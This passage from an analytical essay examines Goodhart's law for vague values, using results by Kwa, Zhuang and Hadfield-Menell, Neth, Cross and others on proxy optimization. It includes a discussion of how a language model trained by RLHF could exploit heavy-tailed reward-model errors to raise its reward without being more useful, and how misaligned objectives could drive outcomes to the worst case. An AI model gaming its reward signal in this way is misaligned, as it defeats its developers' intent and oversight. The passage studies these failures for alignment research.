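- The common part's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ times the chance that the common part exceeds t, divided by the chance that the specific part does, goes to zero as t grows.

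Under these conditions, if the optimizer selects options whose total exceeds t, the average common part of the selected options approaches the average over all options as t goes to infinity. If the part specific to v_t is independent and also has a finite average, the selected options' average value under v_t also approaches the average over all options.

The proof divides the possible values of the common part into four ranges and shows that selection changes the average very little in each. In a middle range around zero, which widens slowly as t rises, the specific part has to exceed roughly t. The specific part's tail is so flat there that the exact threshold hardly matters, so selection leaves the distribution of common parts in this range almost unchanged. Very negative common parts are rare, and they require an even larger specific part. An option could also reach t with two moderately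 large parts, but a single huge specific part is much more likely. Options whose common part reaches t almost alone would raise the average a lot, but the fourth condition makes them rare enough to offset that.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a counterpart for light tails. If the probability that the specific part exceeds t falls by an ever larger factor each time t rises by 1, and the common part has no upper limit, then the average common part grows without limit as selection becomes stronger. This happens in the normal model, for example. If both parts are heavy-tailed and the common part's tail is heavier by the margin in the fourth condition, the two parts swap roles and nearly all of the selection goes into the common part.

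A sharpening that scores pleasure and autonomy from 0 to 10 can't have a heavy-tailed specific part, because its scores are bounded. But suppose a good life includes significant achievement, and one sharpening measures achievement by the number of people affected. A few lives affect millions of times as many people as most do, and the optimizer might choose one of those almost regardless of its other qualities.

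Compressing such a scale helps only if it happens before the parts are added together. Taking the logarithm of the whole score doesn't change the ranking, so the choice stays the same. Taking the logarithm of the number of people affected changes how that number trades off against health, so it produces a different sharpening. Kwa and colleagues raise a similar problem with clipping rewards, which would protect a stock-trading agent from heavy tails but give it no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

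### What "average" means

Kwa and colleagues call their result "catastrophic Goodhart" because the strongest optimization does no better, on average, than picking an option at random. Whether that is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense depends on the options, since a random one could be harmless or terrible.

If the options are small variations on a person's present life, a random one is roughly as good as the status quo, so heavy-tailed selection wastes effort without doing much damage. If the options are all the lives a powerful optimizer could arrange, most are probably far worse than the present one, which people have spent years improving. If the present life is worth 3 under v_t and the average option is worth 0, strong selection on a heavy-tailed v_s leads to an average loss of 3 relative to the status quo. Searching through more options helped in the normal model, but it doesn't help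 here.

Independence does guarantee that the result is never worse than average. For any fixed value of the specific part, an option passes the threshold if its common part is above some level, and selecting common parts above a level can't lower their average. Since this is true for every value of the specific part, it is true overall. The outcome can be worse than a random option under v_t only if the parts depend on each other.

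### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues were motivated by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers often use to train language models. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence.

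Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the reward's error is heavy-tailed. To raise its average reward by c, the trained model only needs to produce outputs with a very large reward t about c/t of the time. With a heavy tail, such outputs aren't very rare in the original model, so the penalty for making them slightly more common shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore become arbitrarily high while the outputs are no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that such models exist, but they don't claim that training will usually find them.

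They then measured the tails of two reward models that are small by 2026 standards, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked roughly normal for the Pythia model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

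Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with especially high rewards. The best one found had a reward of about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for Llama's usual output, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A model that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a large KL divergence from the original of more than 13 nats. The heavy-tailed theorem requires a large gain at a small divergence. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search couldn't rule out much higher rewards elsewhere.

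This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models had light tails in the range anyone could reach. It is weaker evidence about sharpenings, because the theorem concerns the tail of the specific part, and measuring one reward model's total score doesn't separate that part from the part it shares with other reasonable standards. A light-tailed total suggests that the specific part is light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. Light tails also can't fully explain how reward models behave, because earlier experiments had found that optimizing a reward model hard enough makes its outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors and usefulness aren't independent in practice.

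### Without independence

If errors are not independent of utility, strong selection can stop improving utility even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. A very high total is much more likely to come from a large error than from high utility, so nearly every selected option has a utility between −1 and 1. They put the limiting average utility at 0. It is actually 1, because the error's normal tail favours options at the top of that range, but utility still stops improving. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 at every level of utility, average utility would grow without limit, so making the estimates more accurate for the best and worst options made the result of strong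 selection worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as the optimizer demands a proxy value above an ever higher threshold m. In their first case, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For large m, the average goal is about

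(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

If a = 1, b = 0.5 and c, the covariance, is 0, the goal rises by about 0.67 for each unit of m. It rises by 0.6 if c is 0.5, and by 1 if c is −0.5. So dependence changes the rate, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Without that assumption, the goal can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same expression gives a fall of 0.25 per unit of m, because the proxy and the goal are then negatively correlated.

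They also show that, among the options above the threshold, the correlation between the proxy and the goal goes to zero as m grows. They call this combination "benign" Goodhart. It is closely related to the separation of winners in the normal model. Near the top, v_s gives little information about which option is best under v_t, even though all the candidates are good under v_t.

The second case combines dependence with a heavy tail. The goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The discrepancy is heavy-tailed and is more likely to be very large when the goal is smaller. Selecting for a high proxy therefore selects for a large discrepancy, and so for a small goal. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. This is much worse than the independent case, where the average would have stayed at 1 by the theorem for independent parts.

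In this example, the average goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. If discrepancies above x occur with frequency proportional to 1/x², the average goal at a threshold of 100 is about one ten-thousandth. With 1/x³, it is about one millionth, because when huge discrepancies are rarer, an option needs an even smaller goal to have a realistic chance of producing one. So a lighter tail isn't always safer when the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other.

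Majka and El-Mhamdi built the harmful dependence into this example, so it shows that such dependence is possible, but not how common it is. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a mismatch between an AI's objective and its developer's intent is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so the worst case is "plausibly" the default under strong optimization. The theorems don't establish this, because they cover only what follows from particular kinds of dependence. Estimating how common each kind is would require other evidence.

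Admissible sharpenings also have some protection that an arbitrary proxy lacks, because they must agree on the clear cases. If a life is so unhealthy and insecure that it is clearly worse than the ordinary one, v_s must also rank it lower, so it can't be selected while the ordinary life is available. A sharpening whose specific part could outweigh any amount of suffering would break this rule and so be inadmissible. But the rule only excludes choices that are clearly worse than the ordinary life, so strong selection can still favour a borderline case.

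## Trade-offs: when gains under one sharpening cost another

If the parts of each sharpening vary independently, strong selection under v_s never leads to an outcome that is worse, on average, than a random option. This no longer holds when goods depend on the same limited resources. For example, a life may contain an extraordinary amount of pleasure but little autonomy because the person spent their limited time and money on pleasure.

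In a simple example, pleasure, x, and autonomy, y, each range from 0 to 1, and a life is possible if x + y is at most 1. As before, v_s puts a weight of 0.7 on pleasure and v_t a weight of 0.3. Across all possible lives, counted equally, v_s and v_t have a positive correlation of about 0.35, because more of either good raises both values. But the optimizer picks a life on the *frontier*, where increasing one good requires reducing the other. There x + y equals 1, so v_s is 0.3 + 0.4x and v_t is 0.7 − 0.4x, and every gain under v_s is an equal loss under v_t. The best life under v_s is (1, 0), all pleasure and no autonomy. It is worth 0.3 under v_t, slightly less than the average of 0.33 across all possible lives.

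### Goods that the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a harsher conflict, in which the objective omits some goods. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so a cost function that rises with every attribute must stay within a fixed limit. The person gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

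Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score even though the objective doesn't penalize the missing attribute, so the state couldn't have been the best one.

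Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and the system starts with 3 of each and 6 of the other two, for a utility of 18. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility can rise to 20 before falling to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. They found that utility eventually falls whichever two attributes the objective includes.

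The theorem about minimums doesn't by itself imply any harm, since a missing attribute might hardly matter. A second theorem gives a condition for harm, known in later work as Compactness. Roughly, it requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. If this holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot can push utility below any level.

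Compactness tends to hold when goods have diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in an attribute's *sensitivity*, the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra cost. If each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, Compactness holds under some further technical conditions. The robot keeps adding to what is already plentiful, and gives up increasing amounts of what has become scarce to do so.

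### When the omission makes things worse

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks Compactness is the wrong condition. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two goods, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and a state is affordable if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Suppose total utility is the sum of two goods, x and y, and each further unit of either good takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each good, for a total utility of about 6.64. An optimizer that counts only x reduces y to zero and raises x to about 4.25, so total utility ends at about 4.25.

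Whether this makes things worse depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), even though the optimizer has eliminated all beauty. Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the actual minimums or the starting point, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. The second theorem guarantees harm only if beauty could fall low enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

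Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and it seems reasonable to think that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks every state as before, so optimizing x is still harmful from (3, 3). But Compactness now fails, because every state has a utility of at least 0, however negative its amount of beauty. The set of feasible states with a utility of at least 0 therefore extends forever in that direction.

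Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best affordable state has more than the minimum of at least one good that the objective omits.
- *Actual Balance* holds if the status quo has more than the minimum of some omitted good, and every affordable state with the minimum of that good is worse than the status quo.

Full optimization drives the omitted goods to their minimums. Minimal Balance then implies that the result isn't the best available, so there is regret in the earlier sense. Actual Balance implies that the result is worse than the status quo. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

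Neither condition implies that every reduction in an omitted good is harmful. In Neth's example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications might do better research overall by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. Actual Balance implies only that the department would do worse research than it does today if its papers had the least possible significance, however many it published. This is plausible if the present state of affairs is fairly well rounded.

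The results describe where optimization ends up but not how quickly it gets there. Utility may rise for a long time before it falls, or it may fall from the start.

### Stating the failure without a scale

The conditions differ in how much they assume about the measurement of value. Neth proves that Compactness survives a change of unit or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the S-shaped function shows that it doesn't survive every change that preserves the ranking of states. Actual Balance survives all such changes, so it requires only an ordering. Minimal Balance requires even less, because it survives any change that leaves the same states at the top.

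This helps with vague values, which have no natural unit. Neth adds in passing that the ordering "need not be complete". That makes sense because Actual Balance compares the status quo only with states where some omitted good is at its minimum, so other pairs of states could have no ranking.

A vague value gives this kind of incomplete ordering, because neither of two lives is determinately better when admissible sharpenings rank them differently. We can then read Actual Balance as requiring that the status quo is determinately better than every possible life with, say, no autonomy. If so, an optimizer that ignores autonomy produces a life determinately worse than the status quo, and we can say this without choosing a sharpening.

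But an optimizer that maximizes an admissible sharpening can't choose a life determinately worse than the status quo while the status quo remains available. The strongest version of proxy failure therefore applies only to objectives outside the admissible set. A sharpening of "a good life" that ignores autonomy is probably outside it, since even a sharpening that gave pleasure a weight of 0.9 was inadmissible.

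Whether Actual Balance holds can also be borderline. On the frontier x + y = 1, the best life with no autonomy is (1, 0), and its value equals the weight on pleasure. If the status quo is (0.4, 0.4), which is worth 0.4 at every weight, Actual Balance holds for weights below 0.4 and fails for the rest of the admissible range. Even if people agreed on everything a policy that abolishes autonomy would do, there could still be no fact about whether it makes life worse.

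### Weighing the same goods differently

Neth mentions another kind of proxy that the model doesn't cover, which includes every good but weights them wrongly. This is much closer to the relationship between two admissible sharpenings. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study such objectives, which they call *tradeoff proxies*. A tradeoff proxy rises whenever any attribute that people care about rises, just as human value does. The two can differ only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

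Cross and colleagues ask how bad the outcome can be when an AI optimizes such a proxy with unlimited power. Their definition of a bad outcome is demanding. For a given level η, a proxy is η-catastrophic if human value ends up at or below η for every starting point and every method of optimization. The main theorem assumes that the amounts of the attributes have limits:

*An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less.*

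One direction is fairly simple. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute, so its best state must lie on the frontier, and if the proxy is η-catastrophic, human value at that state can't exceed η. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues show that every frontier point is the unique best point for some tradeoff proxy. The region of states with at least as much of every attribute as the frontier point, and more of at least one, contains no possible states. They construct a surface that bends tightly around this region and touches the possible states only at the chosen point, then build a proxy that is constant on the surface and higher only beyond it. With two attributes, the surface is a curve that can look almost like a right angle with its corner at the chosen point.

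In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but reduce the number of meals. A tradeoff proxy can score highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest, even though higher satisfaction always raises the score. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Cross's informal account of the work, adds that the attributes could instead be the values of individual people. An objective that counts everyone's interests could then still favour an outcome that sacrifices one person almost completely.

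The bottom of the frontier usually isn't the worst possible state. For an outcome to be the worst under one increasing value function and the best under another, no other possible state can have more of everything or less of everything. Cross and colleagues draw a diamond-shaped region with such points but consider it unnatural. At the other extreme, if pleasure and autonomy didn't compete at all, so that any combination up to (1, 1) were possible, the frontier would be the single point (1, 1), and every increasing value function would be highest there.

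The theorem has two limits that matter here. Cross and colleagues emphasize that it proves only the existence of bad proxies and says nothing about how likely training is to produce one. An estimate would need a probability distribution over proxies. They considered one that favours simple functions, but the probability of a catastrophe then depends on the choice of the language in which one measures simplicity. (They also have results on objectives that agree with human values in almost every state, which raise a different problem from trade-offs.)

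The other limit is specific to vagueness. The theorem allows any increasing function as a proxy, including one that gives autonomy a weight of one in a million. The admissible sharpenings of "a good life" form a much smaller family. Whether restricting the proxy to that family prevents bad outcomes depends on the shape of the frontier.

### A straight frontier and a curved one

On the straight frontier x + y = 1, the restriction doesn't help. An optimizer with a weight of 0.7 on pleasure chooses (1, 0), the same life it would choose if it ignored autonomy. Gaining a unit of autonomy always means losing a unit of pleasure, and v_s gives pleasure more weight. Any weight above 0.5 has the same effect.

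Under v_t, this life is worth 0.3 and the best available life, (0, 1), is worth 0.7, so the regret is 0.4. The status quo, (0.4, 0.4), is worth 0.4, so this life is also 0.1 worse than the status quo. It is worse than the status quo at weights from 0.3 up to 0.4, about a quarter of the admissible range. The life (0.5, 0.5) was also available and is better than the status quo at every weight, so the optimizer passed over a determinate improvement for a borderline one.

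Now suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, x² + y² = 1. Near the end with the most pleasure, giving up a little pleasure allows a much larger gain in autonomy. Reducing pleasure from 1 to 0.99, for example, makes room for 0.14 of autonomy. An optimizer with a weight of 0.7 on pleasure keeps trading until it reaches about (0.92, 0.39), where further trades would lower v_s. Under v_t, this life is worth 0.55 out of a possible 0.76. The regret has fallen to 0.21, and the choice is better than the status quo of (0.4, 0.4) under every admissible weight.

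On this frontier, limiting the admissible weights restricts how low the value under v_t can fall. The tradeoff proxies in the theorem can reach any point on the quarter circle, including (1, 0), which is worth 0.3 under v_t. Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 reach only the arc between (0.39, 0.92) and (0.92, 0.39), where the lowest value under v_t is 0.55.

A loss is still possible with a curved frontier. If the status quo is (0.6, 0.6), which is feasible under the quarter circle, it is worth 0.6 at every weight, so the optimizer's choice, worth 0.55 under v_t, is a loss. The better and more balanced the status quo is, the less room an optimizer has to favour one good without causing a loss.

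A frontier can also bend inwards, so that mixing goods means giving up much of each. If √x + √y = 1, for example, the best life with equal amounts of both goods is only (0.25, 0.25). An optimizer with a weight of 0.7 on pleasure again chooses (1, 0), and the regret under v_t is again 0.4. But v_t assigns this choice a value of 0.3, compared with 0.25 for the best equally balanced life. An extreme choice can therefore be better than an equally balanced one under both sharpenings.

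The harm can also be one-sided, even when both sharpenings are admissible. Suppose a unit of autonomy takes twice the resources of a unit of pleasure, so that x + 2y can't exceed 1, and the status quo is (0.25, 0.25), which is worth 0.25 under both sharpenings. Maximizing v_s leads to (1, 0), which is worth 0.3 under v_t, a gain over the status quo. Maximizing v_t leads to (0, 0.5), which is worth only 0.15 under v_s, a loss.

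### Diminishing returns

So far, each extra unit of pleasure or autonomy has added the same amount to a life. It may be more realistic to suppose that the first bit of autonomy matters more than the last. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a good adds the same amount, and the value of a life is

w × ln x + (1 − w) × ln y

where w is the weight on pleasure. At the best point on the straight frontier, moving a little from one good to the other makes no difference, so w/x must equal (1 − w)/y. Since x + y = 1, the solution is x = w. The optimizer divides the resources in proportion to the weights, so v_s leads to (0.7, 0.3) and v_t would lead to (0.3, 0.7). A weight of 0.7 no longer eliminates autonomy.

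The regret has a neat form. If the optimizer uses weight s and we judge the result with weight t, the regret is

t × ln(t/s) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − s))

This is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two pairs of weights. With s = 0.7 and t = 0.3, it is 0.3 × ln(3/7) + 0.7 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34.

We can't compare 0.34 directly with the earlier regrets, because logarithmic values use a different scale. One solution is to compare lives by their *balanced equivalents*. A life has a balanced equivalent of q under v_t if it is as good, under v_t, as a life with q of each good. For the status quo, q is 0.40 by definition.

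| Frontier | Returns | Choice under v_s | Balanced equivalent under v_t | Best available under v_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | Constant | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Quarter circle | Constant | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Straight | Logarithmic | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Quarter circle | Logarithmic | (0.84, 0.55) | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The optimizer's choice falls short of the best available life by 57% with a straight frontier and constant returns. Either a curved frontier or logarithmic returns cuts the shortfall to just under 30%, and together they cut it to 16%. With logarithmic returns on a straight frontier, the choice is still slightly worse than the status quo under v_t (0.39 against 0.40), because the status quo contains a third more autonomy, which slightly outweighs the choice's much greater pleasure.

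Curved frontiers and diminishing returns have similar effects because they are partly two descriptions of the same thing. In Neth's example, we could measure each good by the resources it uses, writing X for 2^x and Y for 2^y. The frontier X + Y = 20 is then a straight line and utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of X and Y, but the available options and their utilities are the same as before. Similarly, the quarter circle with constant returns is equivalent to a straight frontier with square-root returns. The effects depend on how quickly a good's benefit falls relative to the resources it uses as the good increases, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sensitivity measures.

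The shape also determines how much small disagreements matter. Suppose the weights on pleasure are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, which halves the difference between the sharpenings. On the straight frontier with constant returns, the regret halves too, from 0.4 to 0.2. On the quarter circle, it falls by almost three quarters, from 0.21 to about 0.06. With logarithmic returns on the straight frontier, it falls from 0.34 to 0.08. The straight frontier with constant returns is also the only one of these cases in which weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to lives at opposite extremes, although the regret is only 0.02.

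With logarithmic returns, optimization can also help under every sharpening before it starts to hurt under some. Suppose a person starts on the straight frontier at (0.1, 0.9), with little pleasure and a lot of autonomy. More pleasure is better under every admissible weight until x reaches 0.3. As the optimizer continues from there to (0.7, 0.3), the outcome improves under v_s but worsens under v_t. The balanced equivalent under v_t rises from 0.47 to 0.54, then falls to 0.39. This resembles the rise and fall in the recommendation example, even though v_s always gives autonomy some weight.

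Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could avoid the fall in utility by updating the robot's objective as the world changes. At each step, the objective would include the goods with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot would hold everything else fixed. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the things that made a proxy necessary. Vagueness adds a different difficulty, because the sharpenings disagree between 0.3 and 0.7 about which good has the higher sensitivity, so even perfect measurement wouldn't settle which way to move.

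The clear cases may help determine which kinds of returns are admissible. With constant returns and a weight of 0.7, a life of maximum pleasure and no autonomy is worth 0.7, well above the status quo of 0.4. Many people would say that a life with no autonomy is clearly worse than an ordinary one. If that is a clear case, then this sharpening is inadmissible, and the most damaging row of the table can be removed. Logarithmic returns are consistent with this judgment because they make a life without autonomy infinitely bad.

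But diminishing returns make it more dangerous to leave a good out. With logarithmic returns on the straight frontier, an optimizer that puts a weight of 0.99 on pleasure chooses (0.99, 0.01). That life's balanced equivalent under v_t is about 0.04, roughly a tenth of the value achieved with a weight of 0.7. With constant returns, both weights lead to the same life, worth 0.30. Steeply diminishing returns limit the damage from choosing one admissible weight over another, but greatly increase the damage from using an objective outside the admissible range.

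## Outcomes unlike any on which values were formed

Sharpenings that put weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on pleasure already disagree about some ordinary lives. Other sharpenings might agree about every life that anyone has led and disagree only about lives that nobody has led. Suppose that x measures how much pleasure a life contains, that familiar lives range from 0 to 1, and that two sharpenings of "a good life" value them as follows:

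v_s(x) = x

v_t(x) = x − 0.01x³

Among familiar lives, the two values never differ by more than 0.01. If those lives are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their correlation is above 0.9999. Outside that range, v_t peaks at about 3.85 when x is 5.8, returns to zero when x is 10, and then keeps falling. If new technology makes any life up to x = 20 possible, an optimizer that maximizes v_s picks x = 20, where v_t is −60.

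In the normal model, such a high correlation would have made the regret negligible. But that model assumes the two sharpenings are related in the same way among extreme options as among ordinary ones.

### Why optimization leaves the familiar region

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two ways a proxy can fail at extreme values. One is model insufficiency, where the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the region people have observed. For example, a machine-learning system might fit a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in its data, but those terms might dominate elsewhere, as the cubic term in v_t does. The other is a change in regime, where even a perfectly learned relationship stops holding past some boundary. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric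 boundary layer, so exact measurements near the ground could still mislead someone about wind speeds higher up.

Manheim and Garrabrant assume that there is a goal and that the proxy differs from it. But when a vague value has two sharpenings, neither has to be a simplification of the other. If people have applied "a good life" only to cases where x is between 0 and 1, their usage fits v_s and v_t about equally well.

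They also represent optimization as a threshold c, where the optimizer allows only states that score at least c on the proxy. In the example, no familiar life scores above 1 under v_s, so any threshold above 1 excludes all familiar lives.

Steiner gives another reason why a search would leave the familiar region. If nine of ten models of a person's taste in food rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10, an optimizer that follows the tenth model will serve that meal. The ratings average about 102, so even an optimizer that follows the average will choose it over a meal that every model rates at 10. Familiar meals can't get such scores because the models roughly agree about them.

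In Steiner's terms, the *domain of validity* of a person's values is the region where different reasonable models of those values broadly agree. Its edge is gradual, since the models deserve less trust as they agree less. The relevant agreement is about values rather than behaviour. Two models could always predict the same actions and still disagree about what the person would want in some new situation, which would then lie outside the domain.

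### Countries, moral systems and train lines

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) applies the idea that different measures pick different winners to the meanings of words. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives between the worst and best possible, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. But "happy" still has clear cases, since everyone would agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

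Alexander suggests that children learn what happiness means from cases like these. The millionaire and the prisoner fit a definition based on positive emotion, one based on how people rate their lives, or a mixture, so two children can learn from the same examples and end up with different definitions. In Alexander's example, one person gives Finland a 5 and Costa Rica a 4, while another gives Costa Rica a 5 and Finland a 4.5. They might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean slightly different things.

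This much fits the normal model. Both countries do well on both scales, and choosing by the other person's scale loses only half a point or one point.

Alexander doubts that moral systems fit the same picture. They agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, partly because people judge moral systems by how well they fit such cases. But he thinks that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. If the two systems' scores for outcomes formed a correlated ellipse, the best outcome under one would still be very good under the other. Alexander instead calls a universe of euphoric nervous tissue "completely abominable" from a religious perspective.

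He compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers on that stretch can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Alexander says he doesn't know how to describe this mathematically. The example with the cubic term is one possible description, but it assumes that v_t eventually falls. Sharpenings can also diverge when v_t never falls. If v_t stayed at 1 for every x above 1, the optimizer's choice of x = 20 would be exactly as good under v_t as the best familiar life.

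Utilitarianism and religious morality are also rival theories, and it isn't obvious that both are sharpenings of one vague value. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) discusses a closer case. The three main philosophical accounts of wellbeing base it on conscious experience, on getting what one wants, or on a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today, all three support similar ways of helping people, because money, education and health usually improve a life on any of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings might instead create "happiness machines" that are always blissful but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. Creating them might be the best possible use of resources if wellbeing is only good experience, but a future full of them might lose almost everything of value if wellbeing depends on a list of goods.

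MacAskill and Moorhouse present these as possible moral errors, which implies that one account could be right. If "wellbeing" is vague between the three accounts, they diverge just as much, but an optimizer can't choose the wrong one because no single account is correct.

### Narrow targets

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask how much of the possible value a typical good future would achieve. They assign 0 to human extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. They call a moral view *fussy* if, by its standards, mostly great futures are very unlikely (less than 1%, say) without a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes.

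MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy, for different reasons. On some views, value grows in proportion to resources, and the best use of resources is probably far better than nearly all others. A mostly great future would then require devoting most of the accessible universe to something very specific. Other views cap the value of good things, but if they count bad things separately, even a tiny share of bad things can prevent a future from being mostly great. In one of their examples, a civilization across 10²² stars falls short because one part in 10²² of it is bad.

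They also give a toy model in which value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

If v_s and v_t are fussy about different things, the best future under v_s will rarely be mostly great under v_t, so the regret will be large. But extending the toy model shows that this need not be a disaster. Suppose the two sharpenings share four factors and each has a fifth factor of its own. An optimizer that maximizes v_s sets the four shared factors to 1. If chance determines v_t's own factor, the result averages 0.5 under v_t, sixteen times the average for an unoptimized future. With only three shared factors, it averages 0.25. The value under v_t goes to zero only if maximizing v_s also drives one of v_t's own factors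 to zero, as can happen when there are trade-offs between the factors.

A low score on this scale doesn't imply a bleak future either. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth 0.00001 of the best one would be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Narrow targets are therefore good evidence of regret but weak evidence of losses relative to the status quo.

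### Would humans disagree as badly?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is *fragile*, so that removing a single element of it could make the future worthless. Without boredom, for example, an optimizer might repeat one ideal experience forever. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith tries to reconstruct a formal argument for this from extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the right one among a limited set of options, but the correlation breaks down in the much larger set that extreme optimization searches. Being the best under the wrong function is then no evidence of an outcome's value under the right one, so we should expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

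Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as AI. Some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss or a life of simulated experiences, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of ruined futures. Classical utilitarians, who value pleasure as well as the absence of suffering, think much like negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would seek a universe of bliss and the second a universe of nothing. Even people who want to maximize pleasure could define it slightly differently and therefore favor slightly different ideal substances, which Carlsmith calls "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2". Taken far enough, the argument implies that a person would be in conflict with the slightly different self they become after reading a book.

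People might converge if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Still, he doesn't accept the extreme conclusion. He says the argument isn't conclusive and that its supporters need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also thinks many humans, given such power, would produce something much better than a worthless universe.

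That missing explanation matters in the case of the two kinds of hedonium, which correspond to two plausible sharpenings of "pleasure". Each is the best possible outcome under its own definition. If hedonium-2 contains 95% as much pleasure as hedonium-1 by the first definition, someone who uses that definition loses only 5% if they get hedonium-2 instead. They lose everything only if their definition gives no value to outcomes that fall slightly short of it. Carlsmith's reconstruction assumes this worse case when it lets the correlation disappear completely.

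### An objective that peaks at the worst outcome

Cross and colleagues proved that an AI's objective can agree closely with human value almost everywhere and still lead to the worst case. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of atoms. Human value and the AI's objective are both continuous and cover the full range from 0 to 1. Researchers approve the objective if the chance that it differs from human value by more than α at a randomly sampled state is less than β. However small α and β are, some objective passes this check and still leads to the worst possible outcome as optimization becomes stronger.

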